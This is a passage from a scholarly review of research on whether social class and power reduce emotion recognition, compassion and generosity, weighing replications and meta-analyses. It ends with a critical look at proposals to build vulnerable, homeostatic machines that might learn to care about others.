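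Perspective-taking has been studied less. In two small studies at New York University, students followed spoken instructions from a "director" who stood behind a set of shelves and couldn't see everything on them. If the director asked for the cup when he could see only one of two, the student had to work out which one he meant. Students often got this wrong, and higher-class students had more trouble than lower-class ones. The preregistered replication, with 70 students, found the same pattern as the original study, with 59, but the key p-values were 0.021 and 0.023, so neither result was strong. This task is closer to the failure Fiske described, because all the students were able to take the director's point of view but some didn't.

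### Men, women and the feeling of rank

Later work suggests that the link between higher social class and poorer recognition of emotions may exist only in men. Brener and colleagues (2023), in *Social Class, Sex, and the Ability to Recognize Emotions*, confirmed the link in a preregistered study of 418 people, then noticed that the men accounted for it. They preregistered that pattern, tested it in an existing dataset of 745 people, and found it again.

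Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,197 Americans. Participants watched one- to five-second clips of an actor speaking nonsense syllables, chose the emotion from a list of 14, and earned money for accurate answers. The average score was about 60 percent. Each higher rung on the ladder went with a score about half a percentage point lower, which would be a difference of four to six points from the bottom rung to the top. In an exploratory analysis, women showed no association, while everyone else's scores fell by about 1.3 points per rung.

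If the effect is confined to men, the original ladder experiment is harder to explain, because 59 of its 81 students were women. Thinking about a billionaire might affect women even though their usual sense of rank does not, or the 2010 result may have been partly due to chance.

Lee and colleagues considered whether richer participants didn't care about the bonus. People higher on the ladder were also less precise when estimating how many of 12 photographs showed outdoor scenes, which suggests that some of them were trying less hard or were generally worse at such tasks. Adjusting for this barely changed the result for emotions. But people's position on the ladder did not predict how well they estimated the number of smiling faces in a crowd, so higher-ranked people were not worse at every task involving faces.

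Participants' sense of power was more clearly linked to accuracy. Those who scored one point higher on the questionnaire were about two percentage points less accurate, even after Lee and colleagues adjusted for rank, income and education. This fits the 2006 experiment in which students who recalled having power made more errors in judging emotions. It fits less well with Van Kleef and colleagues' study of pairs of strangers, in which listeners who felt powerful judged distress about as well as the others did. Those listeners had five minutes of conversation to go on, which may matter more than any small difference in skill.

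### The same question with the opposite answer

In *Higher social class is associated with higher contextualized emotion recognition accuracy across cultures*, Kafetsios, Hess and colleagues (2025) objected that the usual tests show only a face or a pair of eyes, although the theory is about attention to social surroundings. In most of their photographs, the person being judged stood between two others, who had either the same expression or a neutral one. Participants rated how strongly the central person showed each of seven emotions.

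In a Czech sample of 338 people, those who placed themselves higher on the social ladder read emotions more accurately, with a standardised coefficient of 0.10. Kafetsios and colleagues found the same pattern among 2,440 students in 12 countries. Each rung was associated with 0.017 points more accuracy on a seven-point scale, or about 0.15 points from the bottom of the ladder to the top. The p-values were 0.034 and 0.048, and the team had not preregistered these hypotheses, so this is weak evidence that higher-class people read emotions better, though it is better evidence that the opposite American result does not hold everywhere.

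Much depends on how accuracy is measured. Kafetsios and colleagues measured it by how strongly people rated the correct emotion. Suppose Anna and Ben look at an angry man. Anna rates his anger at 6 and his disgust at 6, while Ben rates his anger at 4 and his disgust at 2. Anna gets the higher accuracy score, but on a traditional test, where people must pick one emotion, Ben would be right and Anna might not be. To allow for this, the researchers adjusted for people's average ratings of the wrong emotions, but that would remove only a small part of a lead like Anna's.

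They also scored the same answers the traditional way, by whether the participant had rated the correct emotion above all others. Scored this way, position on the ladder did not predict accuracy across the 12 countries. Among the 229 American students, however, those higher on the ladder got fewer right, with a standardised coefficient of -0.15, the same figure Deveney and colleagues had found with the eyes test. The other scoring method had shown no relationship between rank and accuracy in these students.

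Kafetsios and colleagues attribute the positive association to the more independent outlook of higher-class people, who concentrate on the central person and ignore the bystanders. Their results only partly support this explanation. People who described themselves as independent scored higher, and the link with rank was no longer significant after adjusting for independence. But rank mattered more when the bystanders shared the central person's expression than when they looked neutral, even though bystanders with the same expression hardly distract from the central person.

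Whether higher-class people read emotions better or worse can also depend on how class is measured. In one of the analyses by Lee and colleagues, people with more education read emotions better, while people who placed themselves higher on the ladder read them worse. These findings are compatible because the two measures capture different things. Education gives people a larger vocabulary and practice at tests. Once a researcher adjusts for education and income, the ladder mostly picks up differences in how people see themselves compared with others. For example, two nurses with the same qualifications and salary might place themselves on rungs 4 and 7. Results differ even between self-rated measures. Lee and colleagues found no significant association when they asked people to name their class, the question behind the correlations of -0.17 and -0.25. They had used a different emotion test,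 which may be why.

These results fit poorly with the idea that money makes people inattentive by freeing them from dependence. A nursery place costs the same wherever parents place themselves on the ladder, so if that idea were right, income should matter at least as much as ladder position. In Lee's study, people with higher personal incomes scored slightly lower (a correlation of -0.09), but the link was no longer significant after adjustment for other characteristics. Those who lived with another earner scored slightly higher, possibly because they depend on someone or because living with another person gives them practice.

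Lee and colleagues also asked people where on the ladder their families had stood when they were children. Childhood rank did not predict accuracy, which suggests that any effect comes from people's present position rather than habits learned while growing up poor. People who had risen since childhood scored lower, but in the full sample this could not be separated from the effect of their current rank. The two could be separated among the 561 people now in the middle of the ladder, where each rung climbed since childhood went with a score about 0.7 points lower. This is the closest anyone has come to testing the case of the cleaner who inherits a fortune. The result was exploratory, did not appear among people higher or lower on the ladder, and relied on memories of childhood, which may change as people grow richer.

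Later evidence supports only a weaker version of the 2010 claim, that Americans who think they rank highly, perhaps only the men, are slightly worse at naming emotions. Lee and colleagues found that where people placed themselves on the ladder explained only another 0.5 percent of the variation in scores. A meta-analysis by Hall and others, cited by Kafetsios and colleagues, found no significant link between social status and emotion recognition. There is little reason to think that a degree or a large salary makes people worse at recognizing emotions, and no firm evidence that feeling superior does.

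### Compassion and bodily responses

Someone who misreads a face may still be moved by obvious suffering. *Class and Compassion* (Stellar et al., 2012) tested this in three studies. Among 148 young adults, those from lower-class backgrounds described themselves as more compassionate. Another 64 watched a neutral instructional video and one about families whose children had cancer. The lower-class viewers reported more compassion during the cancer video, and their heart rates slowed more, which tends to happen when people turn their attention outwards. In mock job interviews with 106 participants, lower-class people also felt more compassion for their rivals.

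These are the class studies most relevant to empathic concern, because they measured whether people felt for someone in distress. But Rousseau's maxim about exemption can't easily explain the result of the cancer video, because rich children get cancer too. If lower-class viewers were more moved, they may have been more used to attending to others, or they may have imagined what such an illness would do to a family without savings.

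Varnum and colleagues (2015), in *Social Class Affects Neural Empathic Responses*, recorded electrical activity in the brain while people looked at pictures of others in pain. Lower-class participants showed a stronger response, but higher-class participants described themselves as more empathic. Stellar's study found the opposite pattern in how participants described themselves. It would be inconsistent to accept the questionnaire when lower-class people score higher and dismiss it as self-flattery when they don't. Depow and Inzlicht's results suggest that such questionnaires are weak evidence in either case.

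The brain response is hard to fake, but it could reflect vigilance rather than empathy. If lower-class people face more danger, they may react more strongly to a picture of an injured hand because they are alert to injury, even if they don't care about the hand's owner. Showing the same people pictures of a snarling dog or a fallen power line would help test this. If lower-class people also responded more strongly to those pictures, vigilance would be the simpler explanation.

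A similar objection applies to a slowing heart rate, which shows that viewers were paying attention but not what they wanted to happen. Stellar's participants did at least say they felt compassion. With 64 people, however, a correlation had to be about 0.25 to reach significance, and most correlations in the larger studies of emotion reading were well below that.

No one appears to have published a large, preregistered replication of the cancer video study or the brain recordings. The claim that lower-class people respond more to suffering therefore remains plausible. It has held up better than the claims about giving and cheating partly because fewer researchers have tested it.

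### Giving and cheating

In *Having Less, Giving More*, Piff and colleagues measured generosity. In one study, 115 people divided ten points between themselves and an anonymous partner, and those who placed themselves lower on a ladder of social rank gave more. Other participants said how much of their income people should give to charity, decided how many points to entrust to a stranger, or could take over some of a distressed partner's work. Each time, lower-class participants were more generous.

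In the study with the distressed partner, some participants first watched a video meant to arouse compassion. Among them, higher-class people helped about as much as lower-class people. That fits Fiske's idea of inattention better than the idea that wealth removes the capacity to care.

In *Having Less, Giving More?*, Stamos and colleagues (2020) reported two preregistered replications of the 2010 research, and lower-class people were not more generous in either. The original result on sharing concerned the rank people already assigned themselves, so the failures cannot be explained by an unconvincing attempt to make people briefly feel rich or poor.

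Dividing points is also an ambiguous test of concern. A pound means more to someone who is short of money, so a poor person who gives away half makes a greater sacrifice than a rich person who does the same. But someone who has often relied on neighbours may share out of duty, which Hume would have called justice rather than humanity, without feeling much for the partner. Piff and colleagues reported that egalitarian values and feelings of compassion both helped to explain the difference, but there is less to explain if the difference does not replicate.

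The best-known claim about the rich came two years later, in *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (2012), where Piff and colleagues described seven studies. In two of them, observers stood at road junctions in the San Francisco Bay Area and rated passing cars by make, age and appearance. Drivers of higher-status cars more often cut in front of other vehicles (sample of 274) and failed to stop for a pedestrian (sample of 152). In the laboratory studies, higher-class participants were more inclined to make unethical decisions and took more from others. The researchers thought a favourable attitude to greed was part of the reason.

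A car is a crude guide to its driver's class, since some people lease cars they can barely afford and some millionaires drive old ones. Even if it were a perfect guide, richer drivers may cut in more often because they care less about the fine. Another driver would barely notice a fine that costs one driver a week's food, so the rich could break more rules while caring about pedestrians as much as everyone else does.

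Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Social Status and Unethical Behavior*, repeated both traffic studies with preregistered plans, methods close to the originals, and samples large enough to give a good chance of detecting the effect. They found no evidence in either study that people of higher status behaved worse. They also point out that economists and sociologists had long proposed the opposite, that better-off people behave more ethically and generously, and had found evidence for it.

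FORRT's entry *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, in the same online atlas as the e-mail experiment, lists two more replication attempts. Boyce and colleagues included a failed replication in a collection of student projects. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2017) ran four studies on the role of greed, whose results FORRT records as mixed. When they combined these studies with the original, greed made no difference to the relationship between class and unethical behaviour.

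Piff's traffic results now have little support, and the generosity result has only slightly more. It is less clear whether the laboratory studies of cheating hold up, because Jung and colleagues did not repeat them. The replications also do not show that rich and poor people treat others equally well in every setting. For example, an employer deciding whether to pay a sick cleaner has more power over the outcome, and more time to think, than a driver at a junction.

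## When power leaves concern intact or raises it, and what pooled studies show

An employer who decides whether to pay a sick cleaner can use that power kindly or meanly, and several psychologists think the choice depends mainly on what the employer already cared about. In 2001 Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh reported that people with a communal outlook, who care about meeting others' needs, tended to respond to power in socially responsible ways. When people with an exchange outlook, who expect a return on what they give, had power, they tended to pursue their own interests.

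Ten years later, Stéphane Côté and others found a similar pattern in empathic accuracy. People who cared more about others tended to judge emotions more accurately, and this link was strongest among those with power. It was stronger mainly because caring people became more accurate, not because selfish people became less accurate.

*Out of Control!?*, a 2015 paper on self-control and moral values, describes the general idea that power may amplify people's existing dispositions instead of pushing everyone in the same direction. This idea could explain almost anything. If a new manager turns out to be cruel, defenders of the idea can say he was cruel all along. To test it, researchers have to measure what people care about before giving them power.

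### Power between partners

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied 72 couples, nearly all heterosexual. Before the laboratory session, each person made nine choices about dividing resources with an imaginary partner. The researchers used these choices to distinguish people who usually maximised the joint total from people who usually maximised their own gain or their advantage over the other person. They then put one randomly chosen partner in each couple in charge of a five-minute conversation about a real conflict between them. The leader picked the topic and sat behind a sign that read "Discussion Leader", and the other partner had to follow their lead. Afterwards, both rated how strongly they and their partner had felt each of 13 emotions, such as anger, shame and feeling cared for.

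Self-focused people judged their partner's emotions less accurately when they led than when they followed. The correlation between the emotions they attributed to their partner and those the partner reported was 0.34 when they followed and 0.03 when they led. For people who cared about the joint total, it was 0.33 when they followed and 0.38 when they led, which is not a reliable difference.

Unlike the e-mail task, this experiment involved people who knew each other and had something at stake. But only 22 of the people in the main analysis were self-focused, or about 11 in each role. The researchers also excluded 39 people who named the wrong leader or said both partners had been in charge. This made the comparison less random, because couples who share control even when told not to may be unusually considerate.

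The Berkeley team also asked students to report every evening, for one or two weeks, how much power they had in their relationship that day and how much they had tried to see their partner's point of view. Self-focused students reported trying less on days when they had more power, while the others reported trying about as much as usual. The diaries can't show whether the power or the drop in effort came first, since a quarrel could make someone both insist on having their way and stop listening. Power did not significantly increase perspective-taking among people who were already focused on their partner in any of the team's studies, although the researchers had expected it to.

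Power may have a larger positive effect on forgiveness. Johan Karremans and Pamela Smith reported in 2010 that powerful people forgave others more readily, particularly when they were committed to the relationship. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Zhu, He and Sun, pools the results of many studies, including one of Karremans and Smith's experiments. That experiment had 42 people in each group and an effect of 0.43 (confidence interval -0.01 to 0.86), measured in Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a small correction for small samples. Positive values mean that power made people kinder.

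If power does make people more forgiving, lower vulnerability might explain it. Someone whose partner can't easily hurt them again risks less by forgiving. But Ena Inesi and others found that powerful people were more likely to attribute a favour to selfish motives, and so felt less grateful for it. A husband with more power than his wife might therefore forgive her for being late, but also suspect her of wanting something when she brings him breakfast.

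### Having someone to look after

Marianne Schmid Mast, Klaus Jonas and Judith Hall reported in 2009 that power improved perspective-taking among leaders concerned with their subordinates' well-being, but not among those concerned with output. Their comparison resembles the one between the two versions of Ruth, the warehouse manager. The finding fits Guinote's theory better than Magee and Smith's, because the effect of power depended on the leaders' goals. Overbeck and Park's simulated professors, who got to know their students better than the students got to know them, may also have felt responsible for the students.

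Leigh Tost and Hana Johnson studied responsibility directly in 2019 and found that superiors showed more solidarity with their subordinates, meaning that they identified with them and acted on it, when the situation emphasised social responsibility. In one of their experiments, according to Zhu and colleagues, assigning people to a powerful role increased solidarity by 0.40 (interval 0.06 to 0.73), while asking them to recall having power made almost no difference (0.06, interval -0.28 to 0.39). Each comparison involved 71 people with high power and 71 with low power.

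The experiment is weak evidence for this contrast. If the groups were separate, the difference between the two effects is 0.34, with an interval from about -0.13 to 0.81, so it could be due to chance. Zhu's team also found no general advantage for assigned roles across many pooled experiments. The average effect on prosocial behaviour was -0.10 for roles and similar methods, and -0.03 for recalling or imagining power. The contrast still makes sense, because a powerful role involves responsibility for somebody, which is missing when a person only writes about having once been captain of a team.

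### Power without respect

Powerful people often have high status too, so researchers who don't separate the two may mistake the effects of status for those of power. In 2016 Steven Blader, Aiwa Shirako and Ya-Ru Chen reported that status increases perspective-taking while power reduces it. One explanation is Fiske's idea that people watch those they depend on. People keep their status only as long as others respect them, so they have reason to keep track of what others think. Power gives them less reason to do so, since a landlord, for example, can collect the rent without knowing what his tenants think of him.

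Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012), in *The destructive nature of power without status*, tested what happens when people have power without status or status without power. They told 213 students that they would work online with a partner at an imaginary consulting firm. Some were given the role of "Idea Producer", which other students supposedly admired. The rest were given the role of "Worker", which involved checking for typing errors and which other students supposedly looked down on. Everyone then chose which tasks their partner had to complete to enter a draw for $50. Half the students learned that a partner who disliked the tasks could remove them from the draw, while the other half were safe from retaliation.

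The list contained five harmless tasks, such as telling a funny joke, and five that students in an earlier survey had found demeaning, such as barking like a dog or saying "I am filthy" five times. Students who had power but low status chose 1.12 demeaning tasks on average, and those who had power and high status chose 0.67. The difference is about d = 0.41, with an interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.78. Among students with less power, status made no significant difference.

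This experiment tests vulnerability more directly than most research on power, because all the students could set tasks for a partner, and those with "high power" differed only in that the partner couldn't punish them. Safety alone did not make students crueller, since admired students who were safe chose no more of the demeaning tasks than students who could lose their place in the draw. Students who were both safe and looked down on chose the most, perhaps because they resented their role and could take it out on someone at no risk. But the evidence for the key result is only moderately strong (p = 0.03), and making a stranger bark like a dog three times is a mild form of cruelty.

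*Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful* reports a similar pattern in a survey of 78 working adults in the United States and an experiment with 142 people. In both, people with power helped less if they lacked status, but status made no such difference among people without power.

In experiments with 824 people, reported in *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that those in high-power roles were more willing than those in high-status roles to prevent harm or give help when doing so could damage their own reputation. One might have expected the reverse if respect makes powerful people kinder. In one of the experiments, people in high-power roles were also more willing than people with low power or low status.

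These findings are compatible with Blader's, because people can pay close attention to what others think and still be unwilling to risk their good opinion. Suppose a popular surgeon sees a colleague bullying a nurse. She knows how everyone in the room feels, including how annoyed they would be if she made a scene, and that may be why she keeps quiet. The hospital director may be less aware of the mood but can step in without worrying about it. His stepping in doesn't show that he cares more about the nurse than the surgeon does, because he risks less by speaking up.

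Two further studies by Hadar and colleagues relied on existing differences between people. Among 150 people who divided money anonymously, those who felt more powerful gave more, and those who felt they had more status gave less. Among 1,135 Twitter users, those with higher status on the site took longer to speak up for others. Anonymous giving is better evidence of concern than a public gesture because it earns the giver no credit. But generous people may feel powerful for other reasons, such as having many friends who owe them favours.

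### Concern for whom?

Heidi Roizen, who ran a software company, told Steve Jobs on a business call that her father had died. He asked why she was working, then drove to her house and sat with her for hours while she talked. Feenstra, Oedzes and colleagues (2022), in *Rival or comrade?*, use this story to point out that almost nobody has studied how powerful people treat each other. They reviewed 339 studies of how power affects the way people treat others. In 206 of these, the researchers specified only the participant's power, not the other person's. Only four studies looked at how powerful people treat each other, and only one of the four could compare this with how they treat people without power. That study had 117 participants spread over 18 conditions, too few to show much.

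The gap makes it harder to interpret the rest of the research. A chief executive who comforts another chief executive but ignores a cleaner hasn't lost the capacity for concern. She may reserve it for people she sees as members of her own group. Feenstra and colleagues suggest that powerful people might see their peers this way, though they might also see them as rivals. Rousseau's maxim about exemption explains Jobs's behaviour without group loyalty, since a rich man can lose his father too. To separate the explanations, researchers could compare how powerful people react to a peer's bereavement and to a peer's eviction. If only shared vulnerability matters, someone who feels secure in her own home should have little sympathy for the evicted peer.

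The other person's power over the participant also matters. *Actor and partner power are distinct and have differential effects* reports that people behaved more communally, giving priority to their partner's needs and goals, when their partner had more power over them. Their own power was related instead to inhibition, and those with less of it held back more. The main results also appeared in relationships with bosses. So a woman who gains power over her husband may stay just as attentive to him if she still depends on him as much as before. She may become less attentive if she stops depending on him, even if she gains no power over him.

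This distinction matters more to the question about vulnerability than the difference between leaders and followers does. It suggests that people pay less attention to others' needs when they stop depending on them, as Fiske's and Magee and Smith's theories imply. But people can meet a powerful person's needs without caring about that person, as when an employee fetches his boss's coffee because he is afraid of her.

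### Pooled studies of accuracy

One meta-analysis combined studies of how accurately people perceive others and how this relates to their socioeconomic status, how dominant their personality is, or whether researchers had assigned them a higher or lower role. On standard tests, such as naming the emotion in a photograph, people of higher socioeconomic status were more accurate. People in higher assigned roles remembered better what others had said. A dominant personality made no difference overall, but people whose dominance was responsible and empathic were more accurate, and people whose dominance was aggressive and egoistic were less accurate. This again fits the idea that the effect of power depends on the kind of person who has it.

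One result in the analysis supports the older view. In live interactions, people in higher assigned roles were worse at working out what others thought or felt. But methodological problems in the underlying studies put this result in doubt. Accuracy in a conversation also depends on both people. If an employee hides her irritation from her boss, he will seem unperceptive however closely he watches her. The Berkeley researchers tried to allow for this by adjusting for how self-focused each partner was, and their result held.

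When researchers measure existing rank instead of assigning it, people's skill at judging emotions may also have come before their rank. In one study, business students who were better at judging emotions were more likely to emerge as leaders of their groups.

### Pooled studies of helping

Zhu, He and Sun's meta-analysis combined 106 effects from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people. Researchers had temporarily given people high or low power, then measured donations, cooperation, helping or similar behaviour. The average effect was -0.08, with a confidence interval from -0.26 to 0.11. On average, feeling temporarily powerful rather than powerless probably makes little difference to how kindly people behave. Because the studies compared high power with low power, the result can't rule out a change that both groups shared.

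Effects vary enormously around the average. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the true effects of different experiments mostly fall between about -1.4 and 1.2. Individual results range from -2.20 to 1.89, and either extreme is about as large as the difference in height between men and women. It is hard to believe that a few minutes of word puzzles or role play can change anyone's kindness that much. Some of the original experiments probably had serious flaws, or measured behaviour that depended heavily on small details of the situation.

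One such detail was whether others could see the good deed. In ten results from public situations, power increased prosocial behaviour by 0.75 on average. In 13 results from private situations, the average was -0.37, with an interval from -0.76 to 0.02. For example, Yao and others found that powerful people gave more than powerless people when the charity would name its donors, and less when it would not. Power also increased giving by 0.72 when a request stressed what the giver would gain, but made no clear difference when the request stressed the good that the gift would do.

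These figures suggest that powerful people care more about their image than powerless people do, which would be a reason not to take their public generosity for compassion. The conclusion is not very secure. Four of the ten public results come from a thesis by Yang Chi and an article by Yang and others, which list the same group sizes and the same percentages of women for their experiments, so the meta-analysis may have counted two experiments twice. The other six results average about 0.6, but they come from only two papers. Five of the ten public results also count among the 11 for self-interested appeals. Hadar's study of anonymous giving is evidence against the conclusion, and Imada and colleagues found that making people feel powerful had no detectable effect on their concern for reputation.

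The table of individual results in Zhu and colleagues also contains misprints. In 22 of the 106 rows, the estimate lies outside its confidence interval, nearly always because one has a minus sign and the other doesn't. Where the text describes the original experiment, the estimate has the right sign, so the errors are probably in the intervals. The simple average of the printed estimates is -0.04, close to the overall result, which suggests the misprints didn't affect it.

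Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, pooled 261 effects from 154 papers, including surveys as well as experiments. The correlation between power and a group of behaviours that included helping, donating and trusting was -0.07 (interval from -0.15 to just above zero), equivalent to a d of about -0.15. In both this and the other meta-analysis, any average effect is small, but the two are not independent because they share many of the same experiments.

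Wei and Jiao also distinguished objective power, such as rank in a company, from felt power. The two correlated at about 0.42, so many people in high positions did not feel especially powerful. People who felt more powerful showed less "inhibited" behaviour (-0.16), while those with more objective power showed slightly more of it (0.09). This is weak evidence that real authority makes people more considerate and that only the feeling of power makes them careless. Inhibited behaviour included silence and avoidance as well as helping, and the result for objective power came from only five papers. Wei and Jiao also classified role-playing experiments as studies of felt power, so a student who really controlled a partner's bonus would count as merely feeling powerful.

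Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, reports that pooled studies found people of higher social class slightly more likely to act generously or cooperatively. This contradicts Piff's claim about generosity, though giving is an ambiguous measure of compassion whichever class gives more.

### Results that never appeared

Publication bias is a particular problem when journals find results in either direction interesting, as with "power corrupts" and "power makes people generous". If journals published both kinds of result and rejected those near zero, the average effect could stay near zero while individual published effects were far too large. A funnel plot, which shows whether small studies lean in one direction, might still look symmetrical.

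Zhu's team found a roughly symmetrical funnel plot and no significant asymmetry in a statistical test (p = 0.56). These checks give some assurance that the average isn't biased, but little that the individual effects aren't exaggerated. The unpublished work the team included, mostly theses, is more helpful. The 36 unpublished effects averaged -0.16 and the 70 published ones -0.03, not a significant difference. If journals were hiding null results, the individual unpublished effects should also be closer to zero than the published ones, which would be easy to check.

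Wei and Jiao also used a funnel plot, along with a "fail-safe" number, which estimates how many unseen null results would make a pooled result non-significant. For the behaviours that included helping, that number was 139, below the usual benchmark of 215 for 41 effects. In such cases they applied a correction that estimates which studies are missing and fills them in. The pooled result is therefore only weak evidence that power slightly reduces helping.

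### Bolder and happier, but not less kind

In the largest meta-analysis, Sabey and colleagues combined 1,712 effects from 813 samples, with 269,534 participants, and concluded that the evidence supports the approach-inhibition theory of Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson. That theory gives several reasons to expect powerful people to neglect others, so support for it might at first seem to show that they do, and to contradict the results above.

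But the analysis tested eight kinds of outcome, none of which was empathy, perspective-taking or compassion. The approach outcomes were attention to rewards, automatic thinking, positive feelings and uninhibited behaviour, and the inhibition outcomes were attention to threats, controlled thinking, negative feelings and inhibited behaviour. That these changes lead to a lack of concern is a further prediction, which the pooled results don't test. A manager who feels cheerful, decides quickly and speaks first in meetings may still be as upset as anyone else when a colleague falls ill. The abstract of the meta-analysis mentions no test for publication bias, but even if bias has inflated the effects, the outcomes measured would be the same.

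Uninhibited behaviour can be kind or unkind. In *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), an article from Arizona State University's W. P. Carey School of Business, Sabey says that power makes people more likely to help others and speak up, but also to be aggressive and take risks. "Power is like caffeine," he says, because it strengthens a person's normal tendencies.

This could produce an average effect of zero on helping. Suppose ten people each have ten points to share with a stranger, and without power they all stay close to an even split. With power, the five most generous give eight points and the other five give two. The average is still five. Everyone has become bolder, and what the stranger receives depends much more on whom he meets, but a researcher who compared only the averages would report that power had no effect. If this happens, giving should vary more in high-power groups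 than in low-power ones, which researchers could test with the standard deviations they have already published.

Defenders of the theory also disagree about how to classify helping. Wei and Jiao treat it as inhibited behaviour because it involves attention to others, so they expect power to reduce it. They treat perspective-taking as approach behaviour, which power should increase, although the early experiments had set out to show that power reduces it. Sabey's account suggests that people help more freely once they have power. Researchers can therefore count either more or less helping as support for the theory, depending on how they classify it.

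Power was associated with more positive and fewer negative feelings, and Sabey's team found that feelings explained more of the link between power and behaviour than thoughts did. Someone in a good mood might find it easier to help, or might avoid a grieving colleague to protect that mood. But the experiments by Leach and by Van Kleef and colleagues give little reason to think that a good mood explains powerful people's weaker reactions to distress.

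Aristotle and Rousseau held that people stop pitying when they feel safe, so the theory's claims about threat are the ones relevant to their argument. Sabey's team found that power was more strongly related to the approach outcomes than to the inhibition outcomes. In particular, it increased attention to rewards more than it reduced attention to threats. Giving people power therefore seems a rather weak way to make them feel safe. If concern does depend on feeling vulnerable, most experiments on power may not have reduced that feeling enough to show it.

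## Machines built to be vulnerable: proposals and simulations since 2019

Since 2019, several neuroscientists and computer scientists have argued that machines should be easy to harm, because a machine with something of its own to lose might come to care about what others lose. Programmers can make an artificial agent as easy to harm as they like, whereas psychologists can't put people in real danger, or remove them from it for good, to see how their concern for others changes.

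### Giving a machine something to lose

*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), by Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, proposes robots with soft bodies, which can tear and wear out, and with internal variables that the robot must keep within range to keep working. The design is modelled on homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and so on within the range it needs to survive. Damasio regards feelings as the mental side of this process, so hunger, for example, is how a shortage of fuel feels. "Today's robots lack feelings," he and Man wrote (quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence*, 2019). In their proposal, the robot's reading of its own condition would be its equivalent of feeling and would guide its behaviour.

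Crable describes the idea in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from the University of Southern California, where Damasio works. The variables would stand for the machine's "integrity" or "health", and bad actions would upset them while good actions would steady them. This is a strange way to make a machine vulnerable. If the designers decide that lying to a customer lowers the robot's health, then "health" is just a score for good behaviour, whether or not anything can hurt the robot.

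Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, make a similar criticism of earlier "homeostatic" networks, which kept arbitrary numbers within a set range but whose mistakes could not damage them. Their own network classified pictures of handwritten digits, and at intervals it could "ingest" a digit or reject it. Ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 slowed its learning, and ingesting one from 5 to 9 sped it up, so misreading a digit could make the network a worse learner.

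The researchers then varied how often they swapped the labels on the digits. With no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the vulnerable one. With a swap every hundred pictures, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the vulnerable network went on improving. Man and colleagues didn't compare it with standard methods that adjust the learning rate automatically, so its advantage may have come from adjusting the learning rate rather than from being at risk. The experiment also tested only adaptability, and included nobody for the network to care about.

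A machine that looks after itself might do so at people's expense. Man and colleagues repeat the 2019 answer of giving the machine more feelings, so that it can understand self-interest in others and have empathy. ScienceAlert reports that Man and Damasio expected robots to get better at empathy as they got better at feeling in general. Evidence from people makes this doubtful, because people with psychopathy can be hurt like anyone else but usually don't share others' feelings.

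### From vulnerability to care

In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore, Man, Damasio and others tried to explain how a vulnerable machine would become empathic. They argued that most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise emotions and act sympathetically without feeling, roughly as a sociopath does. A vulnerable machine would start with states of its own to protect. It would also have to work out the states of others and then, as Damasio told Crable, plan "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

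Vulnerability might help a robot work out what others need, since a robot that has run low on power has a model of what running low involves. It is harder to see how vulnerability would lead the robot to help. It could notice that its neighbour's battery is nearly flat and still stay on the only charger.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that being vulnerable can give a machine reason to protect others. An embodied agent is part of the world it acts in, so events can damage its sensors, its motors and the system that makes its decisions. Unless it keeps acting, it drifts towards "terminal states", from which it cannot recover. They define vulnerability as the extent to which changes to the agent's parts make such a state more likely. The agent does best to keep many futures within reach, and they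 call its influence over those futures "empowerment". Other agents can widen or narrow its options, so it has reason to keep those agents in working order. It may also come to treat a partner who reliably coordinates with it as an extension of itself, and protect that partner as it would its own arm.

This argument works well for two rescue robots that need each other to lift a beam, but badly for eldercare, which the paper lists as a use for such machines, because a bedridden patient can do little to widen a robot's options. Like Fiske's secretary, the robot would attend to those it depends on. Christov-Moore and colleagues point out that an agent with more empowerment can become less vulnerable, so a successful agent would weaken the vulnerability that was supposed to make it care.

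As evidence, they cite a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a "pet" could move around more, without being told to help. The agent aimed to keep its possible paths through the world as varied as it could, and the simulation counted the pet's states as part of that world. The pet's freedom therefore added to the total that the agent was maximising, which is very different from concern that arises from the agent's own fragility.

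### Drive and reward

One way to give an artificial agent needs of its own is to use a formula from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, which they proposed as a theory of how animals learn to meet their bodily needs. An animal's internal state is a list of numbers h₁, h₂ and so on, for things like glucose and temperature, and each has an ideal value, or set point, s₁, s₂ and so on. The drive, D, measures how far the animal is from its set points:

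D = (|s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The constants n and m determine how steeply the drive rises as the animal moves away from its ideal state. The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it. The animal, or the program, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximizes this discounted reward also minimizes its discounted deviations from the set points.

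In one of the simulations described below, an agent has one variable, energy, with a set point of 0. Its drive is the square of its energy level (n = 2, m = 1), and the program multiplies every reward by 100. The agent uses 0.003 units of energy per step, and a piece of food supplies 0.1.

When the agent's energy is −0.40, its drive is 0.16. Eating raises its energy to −0.303 and lowers its drive to 0.0918, so its reward is 100 × (0.16 − 0.0918), or about 6.8. If its energy had started at −0.05, the reward for the same food would have been only 0.03. At the set point, eating would raise its energy to 0.097 and the reward would be −0.94, because too much energy is also a deviation.

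### Seeing a partner's hunger and sharing it

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) put two such agents together. They took the idea from experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh with a neighbour who had none, and they simulated three small worlds.

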